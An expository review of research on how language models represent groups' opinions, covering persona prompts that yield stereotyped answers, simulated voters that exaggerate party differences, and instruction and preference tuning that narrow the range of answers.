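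Durmus and colleagues asked a model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. By default, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8 per cent, although about 31 per cent of both Americans and Russians choose that answer. When they asked how someone from Russia would respond, the probability rose to 73.9 per cent. "Morally acceptable" got 0.5 per cent, while 42.1 per cent of Russians choose it. The model's written explanation referred to traditional family values and Orthodox Christian morality. Averaged over all questions, naming a country still brought the model's answers closer to those of its people, so a better average can hide stereotyped answers to particular questions.

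Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, ran the most direct test on recent models. They put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to four models in seven languages, covering 13 countries. They asked each question in four ways: translated with no country named, from a user who gives their country, with an instruction to answer as if from that country, and with a request to predict how someone from there would answer. The table shows how much each way reduced the distance between the model's answers and the survey answers, compared with the model's default answers in English. Distances run from 0 to 1, and a negative reduction means the model's answers moved further from the survey answers.

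| Model | Default distance | Language only | User's country | Answer as a person from there | Predict a person from there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.34 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.31 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.32 | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, for which the three forms that mention a country worked about equally well. GPT-5.4 improved more than twice as much when it predicted a person's answer as when it played that person. So these models hold information about other countries that their default answers leave out, and a persona prompt brings out only part of it. Gemini's result is less certain than GPT-5.4's because Gemini gave usable answers to only 79 per cent of the prediction questions.

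The improvements look small next to the default distances, but part of each distance is unavoidable because Wedgwood and colleagues compared one answer per prompt with a whole distribution. If a country splits 60 to 40 on a yes-or-no question, even the best single answer is 0.4 away. Scoring the best single answer to each question would show how much of the avoidable error a prompt removes.

The gains were largest on subjects for which countries have well-known reputations. All four models improved most clearly on religion, and GPT-5.4 got the order of countries broadly right, with the Arabic-speaking countries well above the world average and China, Canada and Britain well below. Trust in institutions was much harder to predict. GPT-5.4 predicted far more trust in India than the survey found and missed the unusually high trust reported in China. For Britain, Canada and the United States,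 there was little room for improvement, and Qwen's predictions were worse than its default answers. The models have evidently learned countries' reputations, which helps on religion but is misleading where the reputation is wrong or there is none.

### How a group's name brings up outsiders' descriptions

Language models learn from text that rarely identifies its writer. A blind person's post about tax or football usually doesn't mention blindness, so training on it doesn't teach the model to connect those opinions with blind people. Text that does contain the word "blind" may come from a blind writer, but also from a doctor, a novelist, a charity or a relative. When a persona prompt names a group, the model continues the prompt the way text naming that group tends to continue.

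In a simplified form, the probability of an answer y after a group's name is

P(y | name) = s · P(y | member wrote it) + (1 − s) · P(y | outsider wrote it)

where s is the share of the text naming the group that its own members wrote. Suppose a group makes up 2 per cent of writers and names itself in 5 per cent of its texts, while everyone else names it in 0.5 per cent of theirs. Members are then ten times as likely to use the name, but they wrote only 0.02 × 0.05 / (0.02 × 0.05 + 0.98 × 0.005), or about 17 per cent, of the text that contains it. A small group can therefore have little influence on its own description even when its members often write about themselves. A large group can be in the same position if its members seldom name it. White Americans, for instance, rarely mention their race.

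Even the text that members of a group write about themselves covers only some of their opinions. Blind people mention their blindness mostly when blindness is the subject, so naming the group in a prompt leads the model towards that subject whatever the question is. Their other opinions are also in the training text, but nothing there connects those opinions to the group.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) made the argument about authorship in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* and tested it with 3,200 people in the United States. The study covered 16 identities defined by race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The questions covered topics such as life as a member of the group in America today and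 opinions on political subjects such as immigration. The researchers then told four models to answer from the perspective of each identity, collected 100 replies per question, and checked whether the replies were closer to members' own answers or to outsiders' imitations.

On questions about what life is like for the group, all four models' replies for three identities were often closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers. Across six measures of similarity per model, the difference was significant in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On the political questions, it was significant in 32 of 48 comparisons for non-binary people, 27 for people with impaired vision, 27 for Generation Z and 26 for women, but only 15 for White people. The effect disappeared in more constrained tasks, such as judging whether a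 message is toxic, where the identity in the prompt made little difference to the answers.

When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it first wrote that the speaker could not fully see "images of crowds at the border", although the question had nothing to do with sight. This is typical of how models reduce groups to stereotypes.

These counts measure how consistent the effect was but not its size, and the six measures are not independent because they use the same replies. The models' replies could also resemble outsiders' descriptions even if the models had learned nothing from outsiders, because outsiders tend to describe lives they haven't lived in general terms, and models write in general terms about most things. A second experiment makes this explanation less likely. Wang and colleagues replaced labels such as "Black man" with distinctive names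 such as Darnell Pierre. Texts often carry their author's name but seldom a label for the author's group. With names, the replies for Black men and Black women were usually closer to what members of those groups wrote, with exceptions such as Black men on Llama 2. Names made less difference for White men and women, which is harder to explain.

### Why the answers also lose variety

Wang and colleagues found less variety in the models' replies than in people's for nearly every identity and measure. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically covered only three of five answer categories in 100 replies. When answering as non-binary people, the models kept describing how hard it is to have their pronouns ignored. One real participant wrote about using both "he" and "they", and another about who counts as non-binary. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random, did not solve the problem.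 At 1.4, GPT-4 produced nonsense, and its answers still varied less in meaning than people's did.

Wang and colleagues attribute this flattening to the training objective, which they say rewards the most likely text. That explanation is too simple for pretraining, which pushes a model to reproduce the disagreement in its sources. But text about a group may be too uniform, because outsiders tend to write about what sets the group apart and not about how its members differ. Alignment tuning could also have narrowed the answers. All four models had been through instruction tuning, so the experiment cannot separate the two causes. One of them had tuning data that left out moralising answers, and its answers were flat too, so safety training can't fully explain the flattening.

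Models can lose much more of the variety in opinion for some populations than for others. After further training on survey answers, one model in Ziaei's study kept 11 per cent of the spread of human answers for Nigeria, compared with 70 to 87 per cent for WEIRD countries.

Some researchers assign identities to models just to get a wider range of ideas, for example when looking for ways a new product might cause harm. Wang and colleagues found that this doesn't require sensitive labels. Invented personas with pets and favourite meals usually produced the most distinct replies, and astrological signs or personality types also worked well on some models. With racial labels, GPT-4 sometimes wrote in an affected voice, greeting a friend with "Hey girl!" as a Black woman and "Hey buddy" as a White man.

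### Party stereotypes in simulated voters

Wang and colleagues used models from 2023, and most of their measures concern the wording of free text. A draft paper by Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, looks for stereotypes in survey answers from about 30 models, including GPT-5 mini and Grok 4.1 Fast. The models received profiles of more than 17,000 Americans from the 2021 Cooperative Election Study and predicted each person's position on 30 policies.

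The most accurate model, Claude 3 Haiku, was right 72.1 per cent of the time and made about a third fewer errors than a rule that always gives the majority's answer. The models relied heavily on party and gave much less weight to the rest of the profile. In every model, the typical error in estimated support for a policy was larger for Republicans than for Democrats. For GPT-5 mini, it was 19 percentage points for Republicans, 11 for Democrats and 21 for independents.

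The models also exaggerated the distance between the parties. Shor and colleagues used answers to all the questions to place real and simulated respondents on a single ideological scale. In 26 of 27 models, simulated Democrats and Republicans were farther apart than real ones. GPT-5 mini overstated the distance by 94 per cent and Grok 4.1 Fast by 271 per cent. Larger models generally exaggerated more than smaller ones. Claude 3 Haiku was the most accurate about individuals but overstated the distance by 256 per cent. Both results are possible because the party's usual position is often the best guess about any one Republican, but making that guess for every Republican removes the moderates and dissenters.

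The paper concludes that performance gets much worse for rare groups such as Black Republicans. Its own figures, which come from GPT-3.5 Turbo, give a more complicated picture:

| Group | People | Median error (percentage points) | Policies with the correct majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| White Democrats | 4,652 | 9.1 | 90% |
| Black Democrats | 1,682 | 15.5 | 90% |
| White Republicans | 4,156 | 28.8 | 83% |
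| Black Republicans | 121 | 27.3 | 50% |

The error for Black Republicans is about the same as for White Republicans, so most of it is tied to the party label. GPT-3.5 got the majority position wrong on half the policies for Black Republicans, but the sample has only 121 of them, so their real majority is uncertain on close questions. The comparison among Democrats is better evidence of a racial difference, because the sample of Black Democrats is large and the error for them is 6 points higher than for White Democrats.

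Errors about different groups can also cancel out, so a simulated poll can look accurate overall while being wrong about each group. GPT-3.5's average error was 10 points for the whole sample but 18 for Democrats, 17 for independents and 30 for Republicans. The results also depended on the order of the facts in each profile, which should not matter. When Shor and colleagues shuffled the facts in 200 profiles 100 times, estimated support for a policy varied by 6 to 20 points between the highest and lowest runs.

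### Why asking in another language helps only partly

Asking questions in a group's language does little to make a model answer like that group, even though it should lead the model towards text by the group, rather than the text about the group that its name brings up. Durmus and colleagues translated their questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, and the answers did not become more similar to those of the countries where people speak these languages. Even in Russian, the model's answers remained closer to those of the United States, Canada and some European countries than to those of Russia.

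Recent models behave in much the same way. In the tests by Wedgwood and colleagues, translating a question changed the answers by 0.11 to 0.14 on the scale from 0 to 1. But the changes went in no consistent direction, so the match with the speakers' own answers improved slightly for Gemini and got worse for the other three models.

Language is an imprecise cue. A prompt in Spanish doesn't specify whether the model should answer like a Mexican or an Argentine, and Arabic is spoken in countries with quite different politics. Where a language has few web pages, news sites and state media may supply much of the training text, leaving little that shows what ordinary speakers think. Tuning is another obstacle. The people who supplied preference data for the model that Durmus and colleagues tested were mostly North Americans writing in English. If the model learned from their preferences how to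 handle moral questions, it could handle them the same way in Russian.

Models built for one language have not yet predicted local answers better than the leading general models. Wedgwood and colleagues tested Jais for Arabic, YandexGPT for Russian and Airavata for Hindi. None matched GPT-5.4 or Gemini, and Jais's predictions were worse than its own default answers. The Jais and Yandex models have only 8 billion parameters, so this is not a fair test of local training. Naous and colleagues, cited by Nguyen and Ahmad, found that models trained only on Arabic fell back on Western settings even for Arabic prompts. If that holds more widely, the problem is partly what people publish in a language, which includes translations and writing about foreign subjects, and partly how little they publish.

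The language of a prompt may also affect models differently. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) asked three models for advice on dilemmas such as an arranged marriage, in English or the user's native language, with or without naming the user's country. The advice was scored from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). When the prompt named the country, using the native language instead of English made Claude Sonnet 4.5's advice 0.14 points less individualist and Gemini 2.5 Flash's 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4 showed no clear difference. Both effects are small, and neither would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for testing three models. The paper's larger claim, that the advice is more individualist than local values, is unreliable because several of the survey questions it uses as a standard don't measure what it claims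 they do. Wedgwood and colleagues, for example, list the question it uses for women's careers under trust in institutions.

### Whose account of a country a model gives

The same imbalance affects models' claims about the world. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, prompted 27 models about 155 topics, including historical events and public figures from 12 countries. They used 200 prompts per topic, such as requests for an essay, and split the 1.7 million replies into 70 million claims. They then grouped claims with the same meaning and calculated e^H, where H is the entropy of the groups, using natural logarithms. This is the number of equally common claims that would have the same entropy. A model that made 100 distinct claims equally often would score 100, but it would score much lower if it repeated a few of them most of the time.

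The most varied model, GPT-5, averaged 2,621, compared with 3,110 for the first 40 Google results, which makes search 18.7 per cent more diverse. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) describes GPT-5 as 18.7 per cent less varied, but the correct figure is 15.7 per cent. The gap is probably larger than either figure, since the search sample was less complete. Diversity has increased with newer releases in every family except Qwen. Within a generation, larger models were less varied than smaller ones. Giving the models search results increased variety, with larger gains for the United States than for many other countries. Those results came from a search in the US region, and countries with more varied results gained more.

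Wright and colleagues matched the models' claims about eight countries to Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. For five of the countries, the replies reflected a significantly wider range of claims from the English article than from the local one, and the reverse was not true for any country. Someone who asks a model about an event in one of these countries is therefore more likely to get the version known to English readers.

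The design favours English to some extent. The team chose topics with reasonably developed English articles and asked all the questions in English, so the models may contain more of the local account than their answers showed. Repeating the test in each local language would show whether that account is missing from the models or only from their English answers.

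## How instruction tuning narrows the range of answers

Most of the models in these comparisons were finished assistants, so the results don't show which effects came from web text and which came from later training. To separate the two, researchers question the same model before and after each stage of training. Its answers usually become less varied during instruction tuning, the first stage of alignment tuning. How much variety is lost depends heavily on the example answers the model is trained on, and some of the lost variety is error.

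### One assistant's voice

Instruction tuning has much the same objective as pretraining. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, write the quantity that training lowers as

L(θ) = −E[log π_θ(y | x)]

Here x is an instruction, y is the example answer, π_θ(y | x) is the probability that a model with weights θ gives to that answer, and E is the average over the examples. The loss falls when the model makes the example answers more probable.

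The loss used in instruction tuning does not itself push a model towards a single answer. For any one instruction, the expected loss is H(q) + KL(q ‖ π), where q is the distribution of answers in the examples and π is the model's distribution. Training cannot change H(q), the entropy of the example answers. KL(q ‖ π) measures how far the model's distribution is from that of the examples, and it is zero when the two are identical. If the examples included a thousand people's answers to each question, the model would learn to reproduce their disagreement.

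Instruction sets usually have one answer per instruction, and a small group of labellers or a few other models wrote most of the answers. These tend to be polite and orderly whatever the subject. A base model can continue a text in the voice of a parish priest or an angry teenager, because it has learned from both. During instruction tuning, the model has to shift probability towards what one helpful assistant would write in order to lower its loss on the examples.

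Suppose a base model answers a five-point question as one of two kinds of writer, equally often. One kind averages 2 and the other 4, each with a variance of 0.25. The total variance is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, because each average lies one point from the overall mean of 3. If tuning leaves only one kind of writer, the variance falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to 45 per cent of what it was. The average also moves by a full point, so tuning can cause a location error as well as a loss of spread.

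Instruction tuning can change a model's opinions even when its developers don't intend it to, because the voice it teaches probably carries over to subjects that the examples hardly mention. Few of the instruction examples for Olmo 3 were political, but a model that has learned to answer thousands of other requests as a careful assistant is likely to answer a question about abortion in the same way.

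### From Llama 3.1 to Tulu 3

The Allen Institute for AI built its Tulu 3 assistants on Llama 3.1, a base model from Meta, and released a copy after each stage of tuning. Ziaei gave the six test questions from the World Values Survey to the 70-billion-parameter base model and to the three tuned versions, using the same descriptions of respondents in 12 countries.

| Model | Accuracy | Average error | Wasserstein-1 | Spread ratio | WEIRD countries | Other countries |
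|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 50.3% | 1.12 | 0.52 | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After instruction tuning | 51.2% | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After preference training | 49.7% | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |

Instruction tuning cut the spread ratio by about half, from 1.22 to 0.59, while accuracy rose by only 0.9 points. Preference training raised the ratio by 0.05, and reinforcement learning reversed most of that increase. None of the four models was as accurate as the rule that gives each question's most common answer.

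The base model's answers varied more than people's by about the same amount everywhere. Instruction tuning reduced that variation unevenly, to 81 per cent of the human spread in WEIRD countries but only 43 per cent in the others. The later stages left that gap almost unchanged.

Part of the drop between the first two rows may come from the prompt rather than from instruction tuning. The base model has no chat format, so Ziaei gave it the description and question as plain text to complete, while the tuned models received a chat prompt telling them to simulate a survey respondent. The finding that later stages restored little is more reliable, because all three tuned versions received the same prompt.

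### One base model, two sets of examples

If the narrowing comes from the examples, different examples should narrow a model by different amounts. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras examined this in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), using the 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3. The Think version, which reasons at length before it answers, learned from about 2.3 million examples written by two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct version, which answers directly, learned from about 2.2 million examples covering a broader mix of sources and tasks. Both then went through preference training and reinforcement learning. A third group, RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

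For each prompt in 15 sets of tasks, the team collected 16 answers and converted each one into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. Their measure of semantic variety is the average cosine distance between all pairs of answers:

D = 1 − (2 / K(K − 1)) Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)

Here K is 16, eᵢ and eⱼ are the vectors of two answers, and the sum covers each pair once. D is 0 if all the answers mean the same thing. The table gives changes as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over the 15 sets.

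| Version | Instruction tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

At the instruction stage, the same recipe removed 62 per cent of the variety from Think and 38 per cent from Instruct, which was trained on a different set of examples. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, and particularly to Think having only two teachers. Preference training then removed much more from Instruct, which had more variety left, so the two versions ended up almost equally narrow.

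The comparison in the table is imperfect because Instruct started from the Think version after instruction tuning, not from the base model. Its second round of examples therefore raised variety from 38 to 62 per cent of the base level. This is good evidence that broader examples can partly undo the narrowing, but Instruct might have kept more or less variety if it had learned from those examples alone. The number of teachers may also matter less than Karouzos and colleagues suggest. They count GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 among the sources for Instruct, although the Olmo team had replaced the older replies from both. The wider range of tasks could explain the increase instead.

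Instruction tuning reduced variety especially sharply on questions about values. One of the 15 sets came from PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people from 75 countries talked to language models, often about contested subjects. On its prompts, semantic variety fell from 0.408 in the base model to 0.100 in Think (a loss of 75 per cent) and 0.141 in Instruct (65 per cent). Instruct lost only about 10 per cent on algebra problems at this stage, so the broader examples preserved different ways of solving an equation much better than different replies to a moral or political question.

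Readers could easily miss this loss, because the wording of the answers varies more after tuning. A score for distinct words and phrases on the PRISM prompts rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.72 in Think and 0.68 in Instruct. Someone who asks a tuned model the same question several times may get replies that are worded differently but mean much the same thing.

Two answers can have similar vectors and still disagree. "Abortion should be legal" and "abortion should be illegal", for example, may lie close together because they share a subject and most of their words. Karouzos and colleagues therefore also used a classifier that detects contradictions. On the PRISM prompts, answers from the finished Think version still contradicted one another more often than they implied one another, while those from Instruct did not. Think may have kept some range of opinion, or it may just be inconsistent.

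Think's long reasoning did not cause the similarity among its answers. When the team made the model skip it, variety on PRISM rose only from 0.100 to 0.114. They report that variety did not recover on any task, although in their own figures it rose two- to threefold for news summaries, as the summaries got much worse.

RL-Zero kept between 90 and 98 per cent of the base model's variety on PRISM, so training on rewards can evidently leave the range of answers to value questions almost intact, at least when it starts from the base model. But RL-Zero also changed much less in other ways. Its variants solved 50 to 61 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 56 per cent for the base model and 93 per cent for Think, and a judge model rated their stories about as highly as the base model's. RL-Zero's variety on PRISM therefore partly reflects how little the training had turned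 it into an assistant.

### How the examples set a model's stance

Bhatia and colleagues studied which positions a model takes as it learns from instruction examples. They took four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen3, and tuned each on two popular instruction sets. The first was WildChat, the collection of chatbot conversations also used for Olmo 3, in a version with replies from GPT-3.5. The second was Alpaca, a set of new instructions and answers that text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, wrote when prompted with samples from 175 human-written pairs.

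The team saved copies of each model during training and asked every copy 550 questions on 11 topics, also taken from PRISM. One question was "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" They collected five replies per question, and GPT-4o estimated how likely each reply was to support the topic, oppose it or stay neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgments and agreed with 92 per cent.

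Training the same base model on WildChat and on Alpaca produced different stances. On immigration, WildChat raised the neutral share of the smaller Llama model's replies by 38 percentage points, and the neutral share was near its peak within the first 9 per cent of training. Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 1 point and the supportive share by 15 points. On the other topics too, models trained on WildChat were more neutral and models trained on Alpaca were more supportive.

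These stances match those in the training examples. Bhatia and colleagues searched both sets for material close to their questions and found that 72.3 per cent of the WildChat material was neutral, while 67 per cent of the Alpaca material was supportive. Neither set was meant to teach opinions. The sets also differ in size and in the kinds of requests they contain, so the study does not isolate the effect of which model wrote the answers. But both tuned models started from the same base model, so their different stances show that a tuned model does not simply repeat its base model's views.

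In a sample of 500 neutral examples from WildChat, 62 per cent were refusals and 38 per cent were balanced discussions. The difference matters when researchers compare models with the public, because a refusal is not a moderate opinion. If they score every neutral reply as the middle of the scale, a model that has copied GPT-3.5's refusals may look centrist.

Next, the team applied preference training to the tuned models, using two standard datasets (UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF) and three training methods (PPO, DPO and SimPO). They describe the changes in stance as minimal. In their figures for abortion, immigration and climate action after training on UltraFeedback, the largest change was 27 points, in support for climate action under SimPO, and most were far smaller. But the share of neutral answers fell in all nine combinations of topic and method, by 13 points on average.

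The changes are probably small because the two answers in a standard preference pair usually take similar positions. They differ more in length or tone, so training on them teaches the model little about which side to take. To test this, Bhatia and colleagues had another model write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, then trained models to prefer one side. With DPO, training the smaller Llama model to prefer supporting answers raised its support for immigration by 53 points, and training it to prefer opposing answers raised its opposition by 46 points. On abortion, the shifts were 84 and 90 points. SimPO had a weaker effect.

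PPO barely moved the same model, which the researchers attribute to its penalty for moving away from the starting model. But with another starting model, PPO raised opposition to progressive economic policies by 54 points. Preference training can therefore overturn stances set by instruction tuning, but it usually does not, because developers seldom train on pairs of responses that take different stances.

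The variety of a model's answers can shrink even if its average stance stays the same. In the Instruct version of Olmo 3, preference training removed a further 23 per cent of the base model's semantic variety. A model could keep the same share of supportive replies while the arguments in them became more alike, and the measurements of Bhatia and colleagues would not detect the change.

### Ten answers to the same question

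A simpler test is to ask a model the same question ten times and count the different answers. Liu (2026) did this in *The Alignment Tax* with the base and tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, using 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions. Liu grouped two answers together if at least 40 per cent of all the distinct pairs of adjacent characters in the two answers appeared in both.

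All ten answers fell into one group on 1.0 per cent of the questions for the base model and 28.5 per cent for the tuned model. The average number of groups per question dropped from 9.26 to 3.58. For example, when asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, the tuned model answered all ten times that they pass harmlessly through the body.

This effect was smaller when answers were longer. In a check on 50 questions, the share of questions with a single group of answers was 32 per cent when answers stopped at 40 tokens, 10 per cent at 100 tokens and 8 per cent at 200. The share also varies between models, at 5.5 per cent for a tuned Llama model with 3 billion parameters and 1.0 per cent for Mistral-7B-Instruct.

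The comparison between base and tuned Qwen covers all of alignment tuning at once. To separate the stages, Liu used two other families:

| Family | Stage | Questions with one group | Average number of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr (7B) | Base | 0.0% | 9.28 |
| | Instruction tuning | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| | Preference training | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Tulu 3 (8B) | Base | 0.0% | 9.46 |
| | Instruction tuning | 0.0% | 9.02 |
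| | Preference training and reinforcement learning | 0.5% | 9.31 |

Liu concludes that preference training, not instruction tuning, causes the collapse. This is the main evidence against giving instruction tuning the larger role, but it is weaker than it looks. In the Zephyr family, the average number of groups fell by similar amounts at each stage (0.65 and 0.62). In Tulu 3, it fell only during instruction tuning and then recovered. Neither family lost much at any stage, and the Qwen developers have not released the intermediate versions that could explain the much larger collapse in Qwen.

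Grouping answers by shared character pairs could also hide the effect of instruction tuning, because it compares wording, and Karouzos and colleagues found that wording can become more varied while meaning becomes less so. Over all 790 TruthfulQA questions, the tuned Qwen model's answers formed a single group on 40 per cent of questions when Liu compared characters and on 79 per cent when Liu compared meaning. If the tests of each training stage were repeated by comparing meaning, instruction tuning could account for a larger share of the narrowing.

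Ziaei also tested Tulu 3 and found that instruction tuning removed half of the spread. This is compatible with Liu's result because Ziaei tested a much larger version and counted survey answers across many simulated people, while Liu counted differently worded replies to a factual question. A model can word its explanations in many ways and still choose the same number on a scale for almost every simulated person.

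### How much of the lost variety was error

For a factual question about watermelon seeds, ten different answers are not obviously better than one correct answer. Base models' answers vary partly because the models drift off the subject, misread instructions and get facts wrong. Instruction tuning could therefore reduce variety mostly by removing mistakes, even if it appears to suppress opinions.

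Karouzos and colleagues tested whether tuning reduces variety only by removing mistakes, using six sets of tasks for which a program can check the answers. They measured semantic variety among all 16 answers to a prompt and then among the correct ones only. If tuning only removed mistakes, the correct answers should be as varied as before. When only correct answers were counted, 83 per cent of the loss in variety remained for prompts with strict formatting rules and 57 to 64 per cent for mathematics. For two sets of programming tasks, 38 per cent and less than 10 per cent remained. Removing mistakes therefore explains almost all of the loss for some kinds of task and little of it for others.

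These shares do not apply directly to opinions. A question about the death penalty has no wrong answers to remove, although it can get irrelevant or incoherent ones. On more than 80 per cent of the PRISM prompts, a judge model chose the answers of the finished Think and Instruct versions over the base model's, which suggests that many of the base model's answers were poor. Some of the variety lost on PRISM probably came from removing poor answers, but nobody has measured how much.

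Surveys offer a better check because they measure how much people disagree. The Llama base model's answers varied more than people's did. Its spread ratio of 1.22 means roughly one and a half times the human variance, compared with about a third after instruction tuning. Its average error for individual respondents was also larger, at 1.12 points compared with 0.93 for the tuned model. But its answers as a whole were closer to the human distribution, with a Wasserstein-1 distance of 0.52 compared with 0.71.

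A model can make larger errors about individuals and still match the population better. If 60 per cent of a group answer yes and 40 per cent answer no, always guessing yes is wrong 40 per cent of the time. Answering at random in the same proportions is wrong 48 per cent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), but on average it reproduces the group's 60–40 split. The base model's spread of answers can therefore be useful despite its larger errors, although the closer match does not show a better understanding of the respondents.

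Ziaei's method gives another reason to doubt the base model's spread. The study took each model's most probable answer instead of sampling at random, so the answers varied only because the descriptions and questions did. But such descriptions are weak predictors of how a person will answer. Ziaei estimates that a perfect forecast of the average answer for each description would have a spread ratio of only about 0.31. A model that gives the most likely answer can reasonably exceed this where opinion is polarised, but the base model's ratio of 1.22 is about four times as high. Much of its variation must have been an overreaction to details in the descriptions, and on this evidence instruction tuning removed a good deal of error.

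Error is a poor explanation for the difference between countries, though. The base model had nearly the same excess spread in WEIRD countries as elsewhere, so instruction tuning had no more of it to remove outside the West. Yet tuning lowered the ratio to 0.81 in WEIRD countries and 0.43 elsewhere.

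## How preference training turns a majority taste into a near-uniform answer

After instruction tuning, a model can still give a range of answers to a question of opinion. Preference training changes how often it gives each one. Raters often disagree about which answer is better, but the standard methods combine their choices into one score per answer and train the model to produce high-scoring answers. If 60 per cent of raters favour one answer, the model can end up giving it 98 per cent of the time.

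### Who rates the answers

Developers have published little about the people who rate their models' answers. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, point out that existing collections often rely on small or biased samples from crowdwork sites and technology communities, and include little information about the raters. Their own collection, PRISM, links every rating to a profile of the rater, and it also supplied the value questions for the tests of instruction tuning. Its 1,500 participants from around the world held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and scored the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Despite efforts to recruit widely, the sample leaned towards White, Western and educated people, and all participants spoke English.

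Before the conversations, participants rated how much different qualities matter in a language model, from 0 to 100. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. Value alignment averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26. People largely agree that an answer should be correct and readable, so a single standard of quality works reasonably well for those aspects, but they agree much less about how much value alignment matters.

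Raters' backgrounds also affect the scores they give. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate replies to prompts about gender. Men rated the replies 18 per cent less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27 per cent more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44 per cent more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered ratings, so they are probably differences in odds rather than in points on the scale.

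People within each group also disagreed. On toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, was between 0.33 and 0.44 in every group tested. A more representative panel could therefore change which answers the majority prefers, but it would not produce a consensus.

Ali and colleagues then trained models on the ratings of one group at a time. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points better on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on women's ratings scored 3.4 points better on toxicity than models trained on men's. The scores came from GPT-4o-mini, whose judgments matched those of human experts 85 per cent of the time. The experiment shows that the choice of raters changes the model, but "better" here means better by GPT-4o-mini's standard.

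When a language model rates the answers, as it did for much of the Olmo 3 preference data, minority preferences can be lost before preference training begins. Suppose 60 per cent of people would choose answer A over answer B. A judge model that has learned to pick the answer people are more likely to choose may pick A nearly every time, so the data would barely reflect the 40 per cent who would choose B.

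Raters can only choose among the answers that a model has produced. Ali and colleagues cite a study that found significantly less variation in the preferences of 21 models than in those of 15,000 people across five countries. If both answers in a pair take the same side on immigration, a rater who takes the other side cannot express that view.

### Which Americans the tuned models resembled

The best-known test of whose opinions a tuned model gives is from 2023. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research's American Trends Panel, a series of surveys of US adults, and named the set OpinionQA. They put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and compared the probabilities each model gave to the options with the answers of 60 demographic groups. A model's similarity to a group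 is the average over all questions of

1 − W / (K − 1)

where W is the Wasserstein-1 distance and K the number of options. A score of 1 is a perfect match. The table shows the results for OpenAI's base model davinci and three tuned models, by the political ideology of the respondents.

| Respondents | davinci (base) | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.697 | 0.734 | 0.661 |
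| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.707 | 0.748 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.716 | 0.763 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.715 | 0.767 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.708 | 0.761 | 0.711 |

The base model was closest to moderates and about equally far from both ends of the political spectrum. Text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning, was closest to liberals and farthest from the very conservative. Santurkar and colleagues also found that the tuned models shifted towards the views of educated and wealthy people. Every model represented some groups poorly, including people over 65, Mormons and widowed people.

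Text-davinci-003 was less similar than the base model to every group, including liberals (0.721 compared with 0.774). Its similarity to liberals fell less than its similarity to other groups, and people often summarise this result as tuning having made the models liberal. A loss of spread in the model's answers would also lower its similarity to every group. Suppose a group splits 10, 40, 40 and 10 per cent over four options. A model that spreads its answers evenly scores 0.90 for similarity, while a model that always gives the second option, one of the two most popular, scores only 0.77. Text-davinci-003 gave Joe Biden an approval rating of more than 99 per cent, and real groups of voters tend to be far less uniform.

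The political lean was not the same on every subject. Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 gave conservative answers on religion, for instance.

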